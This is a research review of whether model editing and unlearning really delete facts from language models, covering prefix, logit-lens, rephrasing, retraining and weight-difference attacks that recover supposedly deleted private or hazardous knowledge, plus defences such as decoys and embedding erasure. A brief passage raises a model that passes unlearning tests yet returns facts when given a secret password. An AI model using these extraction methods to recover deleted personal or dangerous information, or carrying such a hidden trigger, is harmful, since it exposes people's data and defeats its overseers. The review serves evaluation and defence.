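An edit that suppresses a fact would leave it encoded but not known. Many facts are in that state before any edit, so a prefix that improves recall in general would raise the recovery rate without providing evidence about the edit. To separate general improvement from the recovery of suppressed facts, researchers can give the same prefix to the edited and unedited models and count true answers in both. Baser and colleagues count them only in the unedited model. The encoding test would also be worth running on edited models. Its passages contain clues to the answer without stating it, so a model that never learned the fact would have to take the same test for comparison.

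### Whether the prefix supplies the answers

A prefix might also encode which answers are likely for each kind of question. The subjects in the test set do not appear in the prefix's training data, but the same kinds of question do. If many training facts are about people's native languages and most of the answers are "French", a prefix that favours "French" after such questions will often produce the right answer without containing any information about the person.

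Earlier work showed that learned prompts can produce correct answers that the model does not store. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) trained a few vectors for each relation to draw facts out of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. The learned vectors scored 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts. But always giving the most common answer in the training data scored 17.3%, and a simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. Learned vectors also produced some correct answers from a network with random weights, which holds no facts.

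They then separated the facts that such controls could predict from the rest. Compared with the handwritten prompts, the learned vectors improved accuracy by 34.1 percentage points on the predictable facts (to 75.6%) and by 8.7 points on the others (to 33.0%). Guessing therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

How much information a prompt can hold depends partly on its size. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to specify all the answers that an earlier study had recovered with such a prompt. At the same rate, the 16-token text prefix for GPT-2 XL holds about 250 bits. That is far too few to specify 1,000 separate answers, but it allows about eight bits for each of some 30 relations, enough to favour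 one answer out of 250 in each. The learned vectors can hold much more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained prefixes of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that had been trained further on mathematics, coding or agent tasks. In 22 of 23 tests, the prefix reproduced at least 90% of the improvement from that training.

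Feng and colleagues also tried to show directly that a prompt can inject knowledge. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the answers to a multiple-choice test, then fitted a prompt to that copy using seven of the questions. When they gave this prompt to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt carried information about the test. The prompt might instead have helped the model use what it already knew. The recall results of Baser and colleagues have the same ambiguity.

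The model itself can also guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. In 510 cases the model had probably relied on a shortcut, such as inferring a person's country from the sound of the name, and 365 facts were probably too obscure for it to have memorised. If a prefix weakens an edit to one of these facts, the model can return to its old prediction by making the same guess again, even though it never stored the fact.

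Several controls would show how much each explanation contributes:

- **New relations.** Train the prefix on some kinds of question and test it on others. A prefix that had only learned likely answers would do little better than chance. Baser and colleagues report no such test.
- **Invented subjects.** Replace each test subject with a made-up name of similar origin. Whenever the model still gives the original answer, it is guessing from the question or the name.
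- **A model without the facts.** Train the prefix in the same way on a model that has never seen the facts. Its success rate there is what the prefix and ordinary guessing can achieve together.
- **A prefix trained without edits.** Fit a prefix to the unedited model and use it on the edited one. If it recovers just as many facts, the method improves recall in general and does not depend on anything specific to editing.

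Guessing likely answers does not explain the best results well. With the MEMIT prefix, the unedited Llama 3 began its output with the correct answer for 71.8% of facts, about three times the score of the better guessing rule in the BERT study. The datasets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of this accuracy comes from stored knowledge. For the edited models, the study reports only agreement with the old prediction, not accuracy. The results make complete overwriting unlikely, but they don't establish that four-fifths of the old facts survive.

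### Edits that exist only in the prompt

An in-context edit changes only the prompt, so any fact the model had already stored remains in it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to reverse such edits, because someone who controls a service could secretly add them to users' questions. They trained up to ten vectors, placed between the editing text and the question, to make the model answer as if the editing text were absent.

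Without the learned prefix vectors, the models gave the original prediction for 0.6% to 2.2% of edited prompts. With the best number of vectors for each model, this rate rose to 78.1% in GPT-2 XL, 82.5% in GPT-J and 84.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five training runs. The vectors also changed 9–15% of the answers to questions that contained no edit.

An in-context edit is easier to overcome in one respect, because the model can ignore the text that causes it. In GPT-2 XL, a single existing token, the marker that opens a new document in the training data, recovered 75.7% of the predictions. With this marker, attention to the question rose from 15% to 38% of its level without the editing text. A weight edit has no such text and acts at the subject's own tokens, so a prefix has to change the key there or outweigh the edit in later layers.

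Their search for ordinary tokens never recovered more than 0.9% in Llama 3.1. Baser and colleagues used a different search and a longer string, and reached 46% in Llama 3 against edits to the weights. A failed search for a text prompt is therefore weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

The same caution applies to the facts that the learned vectors missed. In-context edits do not change a model's weights, yet between 15% and 22% of the original predictions were not recovered. Baser and colleagues failed to recover about 20% in models with edited weights, but this alone does not show that the edits erased those facts.

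## Whether editing can delete private or dangerous facts

An edit that corrects a fact succeeds if the model prefers the new answer when people ask in ordinary ways. Deleting a fact is harder, because the edit fails if someone looking for the old answer can recover it by any method. That person can choose the question, repeat it, try several candidate answers and, if the developer has published the weights, examine or retrain the model.

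Deleting a fact also leaves no obvious answer to put in its place. If a model gives a false phone number instead of the real one, that number may belong to a stranger.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted answer

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran the first systematic test of whether edits delete facts. They count an attack as successful if the old answer appears anywhere on a list of B candidates, where B is the attacker's budget. They argue that allowing several guesses is realistic because a thief can try several passwords and a harasser can write to several email addresses. Someone who asked a company to delete their address would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared on a list of 20 candidates.

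Two of their attacks require access to the weights, and the third requires only the ability to ask questions:

- The head projection attack applies the logit lens at several layers and collects the top tokens from each. In GPT-J, it took four tokens from each of five layers.
- The probability delta attack collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer may rise in the middle layers and then fall.
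- The rephrasing attack rewords the question with a separate paraphrasing model and samples several answers to each version.

The main tests used 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE that GPT-J answered correctly before editing, all with one-token answers. In the basic form of deletion, the edit made the model answer "dummy". After ROME edits on CounterFact, the probability delta attack put the old answer on a list of 20 for 38% of facts, and the rephrasing attack did so for 29%. A single guess was right 18% of the time. After MEMIT edits on zsRE, head projection found the old answer for 89% of facts.

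Patil and colleagues then tried other goals for the edit. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CounterFact facts in GPT-J, with 20 candidates:

| Goal of the edit | ROME, head projection (%) | ROME, probability delta (%) | ROME, rephrasing (%) | MEMIT, head projection (%) | MEMIT, rephrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 67.1 | 49.3 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 98.6 | 36.4 |
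| Make the old answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 34.1 |
| Also keep it out of the top tokens in earlier layers | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 42.8 |
| Spread probability evenly over all tokens, in earlier layers too | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 34.2 | 50.8 |
| Make the old answer improbable on rewordings too | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 41.9 |

The original answer was easiest to find inside the model after an ordinary edit, which makes the model give a false answer. But head projection succeeded against only 21% of such ROME edits on zsRE, so the 99% success rate on CounterFact does not hold generally. The difference may be partly because CounterFact's false answers are of the same type as the true ones, so making a false answer more likely can also make the true one more likely.

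Spreading the probability evenly, which the researchers call the max-entropy defence, worked best for ROME. It also stopped the probability delta attack, which they had not designed it to do. Rephrasing still recovered 28% of the answers, and the defence was much weaker with MEMIT. MEMIT's edits may be more vulnerable because they are distributed over several layers, or they may simply be weaker, since they also did less damage to other facts.

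Including rewordings in the edit did not help, because the protection failed whenever the attacker used a wording that was not in the edit. More forceful edits made rephrasing succeed less often, but they lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points instead of about 6. The pattern was similar in Llama 2 7B, where the max-entropy defence cut the success rate of both attacks on the weights to below 5%, but rephrasing still succeeded for 53% of facts.

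Some of the successful attacks may be guesses, because twenty candidates would cover most people's native languages and the main results include no baseline from a model that never learned the facts. A failed attack does not prove deletion either. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports unlearned models in which the logit lens did not find the forgotten knowledge, but further training brought it back. The paper attributes the failure to altered internal vectors that the logit lens can no longer decode.

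### Training on some facts to bring back others

Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it. If they train it on the deleted facts, its correct answers may come from that training. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the deleted facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help anyone guess the other. They train the model on the first group and test it on the second. If the deletion only blocked the answers, training on the first group may also lift the block for the second.

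Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning method, the method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. After unlearning, the weights must contain no information about the year.

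Deeb and Roger tested three methods for removing facts from Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and another, RMU, disturbs the model's internal vectors on such text. The third trains the model on incorrect answers, so it is the closest to an edit. The facts included dates of 20th-century events and answers to questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

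The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning did little harm to other knowledge. The questions had four options, so a model that retained none of the facts would still score about 25%, but these results are far above that.

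Facts the researchers added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. For invented people's birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so little of the information probably remained. In a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that the first version of this dataset mistakenly gave some names several birthdays, and that the difference appeared only after the researchers fixed this. He warns that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

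A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed. If each fact is blocked in a different part of the model, lifting some blocks may leave the others in place. This is less likely with separate edits, since a single mask or prefix could reverse many of them. The discussion under Roger's post also raises the possibility that, if someone found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, a model could pass the test and still return the facts to anyone who typed a secret password.

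Later studies of relearning differ on how much comes back. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has the most encouraging result. It retrained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics, and the model then answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. A competing method designed to resist relearning did much worse, and 58% of the forgotten knowledge returned on the study's measure. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts removed with a related method did not resurface while the model unlearned further topics. This test was milder because none of the later training aimed to bring the facts back.

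*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that, in three models, the most knowledge returned after retraining when the unlearning method had looked best beforehand. In one case, part of the apparent recovery came about because retraining repaired general damage to the model, not because it restored hidden facts. The unlearning method had left the model with a general accuracy of 26%, and retraining raised it to 55%.

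The result also depends on the training text. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on sentences about other people in the same format as the forgotten facts brought those facts back, while training on text about the same people in a different format did not. A test that trains only on text about the forgotten topic could therefore pass a model that would fail if trained on other text.

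### Removing the fact at its source

If an edit changes only the extraction step, the fact remains in the subject's vector, and another question format or further training may recover it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared editing this step with editing the earlier step where the model looks up the fact. They fine-tuned only selected components of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to teach the models false answers.

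One set of edits gave athletes the wrong sport. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. For comparison, they chose equally many weights by their effect on the model's final output, using causal tracing and a similar method. This second approach favoured components that extract facts. (ROME also relies on causal tracing, but its edits are closer to the lookup step.)

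The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the old knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. The classifiers could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the causal-tracing edits, but much less often after the lookup edits.

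Those results support removing a fact where the model looks it up, but they don't establish that the lookup edits erased it. The dataset has only three sports, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the 20% is plain accuracy, it is below that level, which suggests that the model still favored the false answers and is little evidence of whether the original facts remained. Retraining also showed a difference between the edits only for the athlete facts. With CounterFact, it brought back almost nothing, whichever components the researchers had edited.

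Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't help an editor choose a layer. Guo and colleagues agree, but they argue that a better account of the model's steps does help. Hase and colleagues mainly measured how well an edit took hold, whereas Guo and colleagues mainly measured how well it withstood attempts to get around it.

Knowledge can also survive in the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that methods aimed at MLP layers leave this knowledge intact. The embedding for "Hogwarts", for example, already carries information about Harry Potter.

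The EMBER method breaks each token's embedding into a sum of directions shared with a few other tokens. It finds the directions used mainly by words from texts about the unwanted topic and subtracts them from those words' embeddings. It leaves the rest of each embedding unchanged, so a model can forget Harry Potter and still describe Prince Harry.

The researchers erased 18 topics, one at a time, and tested the models with four-option questions. They then retrained each model on a few paragraphs about the topic and tested it again. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B answered 84% of the questions correctly. In the table, RMU and CRISP are existing methods that change MLP layers, and SNMF is the researchers' own:

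| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct after erasure (%) | Correct after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

RMU alone reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but retraining restored most of it. With EMBER, accuracy was the same before retraining, but retraining restored much less of it. This is strong evidence that a good part of what returns in such tests comes from outside the MLP layers. The paragraphs used for retraining may also have taught the model some answers, in which case the recovered accuracy overstates what the weights still held.

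More thorough erasure also did more damage to the model's other abilities. With SNMF and EMBER together, accuracy on similar topics fell from 92% to 76%, and accuracy on open questions about them fell from 79% to 56%. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day, the model got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The changes affect only English tokens, so the topic may remain accessible in other languages. A user might also avoid the edited embeddings by splitting a name into unusual tokens, a method that gets around edits to MLP layers.

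EMBER removes whole topics, and nobody has yet shown that it makes a single-fact edit harder to undo. The result is still relevant to ROME and MEMIT, which leave the embeddings unchanged.

### What the weight update reveals

An edit can help an attacker find the fact it was meant to hide. Anyone who has the weights from before and after an edit can subtract one set from the other, and Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that the difference identifies the subject. By ROME's formula, multiplying the difference by C, the table of key statistics, gives a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the subject's key. Since a key is not readable as a name, the attacker computes the keys of many candidate names and sees which one matches. A batch of edits mixes the keys together but still reveals the set of directions they span, so the attacker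 can compare candidate keys against that set. To identify the question, the attacker looks for the wording on which the edit made the model much more certain, and then gets the answer from the unedited model.

After MEMIT edited 100 CounterFact facts at once in Llama 3 8B, this procedure identified 99% of the subjects. The correct question was among the top 20 candidates for 94% of facts, and the original answer was among the top 20 for 74%. The attack needs a candidate list that contains the right names and questions, but an estimate of C from 100 text samples was enough. Comparing the two models' outputs, without their weights, identified 68% of the subjects.

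The attack gets its answer from the unedited model, so it is not evidence that the edited model retains anything. It is dangerous because it identifies, among millions of facts, the few that someone wanted to remove. The attack is possible when a developer publishes a corrected version of an open model that people have already downloaded, but not if the unedited weights never left the company.

As a defence, Sun and colleagues mix the keys of unrelated, real subjects into the update as decoys, while keeping its effect on the edited facts. In Llama 3 8B, this moved the average rank of the 100 true subjects from 51, about the best possible for an attacker, to 394, while efficacy stayed at 96%. But mixing in the decoys more strongly cut AlphaEdit's efficacy to 46%, and the model made gradually more errors about the decoy subjects.

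### What each use requires

An edit that corrects an outdated fact only has to work for ordinary users asking ordinary questions, because nobody is trying to defeat it. Youssef and colleagues give the example of replacing Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as Germany's chancellor. It would be enough to test how often the model gives the old answer to reworded questions, in long conversations, and to questions that depend on the fact. A low rate would be acceptable. Erasing the old fact completely would be a fault, because the model should still know who was chancellor in 2023.

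If a company edits a model to remove personal data and runs it on its own servers, an attacker can only send text and read the replies. The company can limit the number of attempts and make sure the text reaches the model in standard tokens. A good test would give the attacker a fixed number of guesses and free choice of wording, then compare the results with those from a model that never saw the person's data. This comparison is easier for a phone number than for a native language, because 20 random guesses at a phone number will almost never succeed. The wording matters. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt to emphasise the words most closely tied to the fact.

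If a model's weights are published, an attacker can also split text into unusual tokens, read internal vectors and retrain the model, so the test has to include all three. Baser and colleagues note that a regulator could do the same to check whether a company has honoured a deletion request. Their token-splitting method also detects which facts have been changed, with an F1 score of 84.2% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). It needs only the edited model, so an attacker could learn that a fact was deleted even without being able to recover it.

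An attacker may also infer the deleted fact from other facts that remain in the model. For example, if the model still lists the same parents for two people, the attacker can infer that they are siblings. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four unlearning methods on family relationships and found that deleting one could require deleting more than ten facts. No method removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping accuracy on the rest at 80% or more.

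The evidence from CounterFact may not apply directly to private details. Patil and colleagues used public facts with one-token answers as a stand-in for private ones, but a home address is longer and probably appears in few documents. An address could be easier or harder to delete, and only a test on such data would show which.

The company that hosts a model can combine unlearning of hazardous knowledge with refusals and monitoring. Once it publishes the weights, a determined attacker can retrain the model and try many settings. For a published model, the minimum test is therefore to retrain it on independent facts, in several formats and with a thorough search for the best settings. The unlearned models in Deeb and Roger's study failed this test. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that retraining on questions from one area of WMDP also brought back knowledge in another, so a test within a single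 area can miss part of the risk.

Skills are harder to test than facts, because it's difficult to divide a skill such as programming into two independent halves. A better standard would require that the unlearned model learn the hazardous material no faster than a model trained without it. Training without that material is also the main alternative to unlearning. Roger notes that this is difficult because the filter has to remove enough text that a large model cannot infer what is missing, without making the model worse at neighbouring subjects, and trials on smaller models only partly predict the results.

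An attacker can insert a false claim into an open model and publish the edited model under a trusted name. If the edit leaves the original fact in place, that helps the defender, who may have only the edited weights. Deleting the strongest components of the edited matrix can often restore the old prediction.

Youssef and colleagues also trained one layer of a model to output the inserted answer when given an edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method identified the inserted answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, and it worked nearly as well on kinds of relation absent from training. However, they made the training examples by editing the original model, which a defender may not have.

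A convincing test of such defences would include edits made by methods the defender doesn't know, as well as unedited models to measure false alarms. An attacker could choose an edit that is harder to reverse, or could hide the edited subject among decoys. Sun and colleagues prove that a defender cannot tell from the update's structure alone whether it contains decoys. A defender who has the original weights can undo the edit by restoring them, and can compare the two versions to help work out what the attacker wanted people to believe.

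### Raising the cost of recovery

A defender of editing can argue that imperfect protection is still useful, because most people who ask a model for a private address will not search for token splits or retrain it. Deeb and Roger accept part of this argument, writing that safety "may only require making information hard enough to access". They prefer to aim for removal because it is difficult to tell how hard access is, and tests of resistance to adversarial prompts have tended to be too optimistic.

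Retraining an edited model on the deleted facts shows how quickly the answers return. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed this relearning more than several older methods did, but not as much as training a model without the facts. The method in *BLADE* (2026) left almost no detectable leaks in one test before retraining, but a single pass over the forgotten data partly reversed the forgetting.

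Making a fact harder to recover protects it more when the model is hosted than when its weights are published. Every attacker on a hosted model has to put in the effort for each attempt, and the company can notice unusual requests and block them. With published weights, one skilled person can retrain the model once and share it with everyone else. The text version of the learned prefix is even easier to share.
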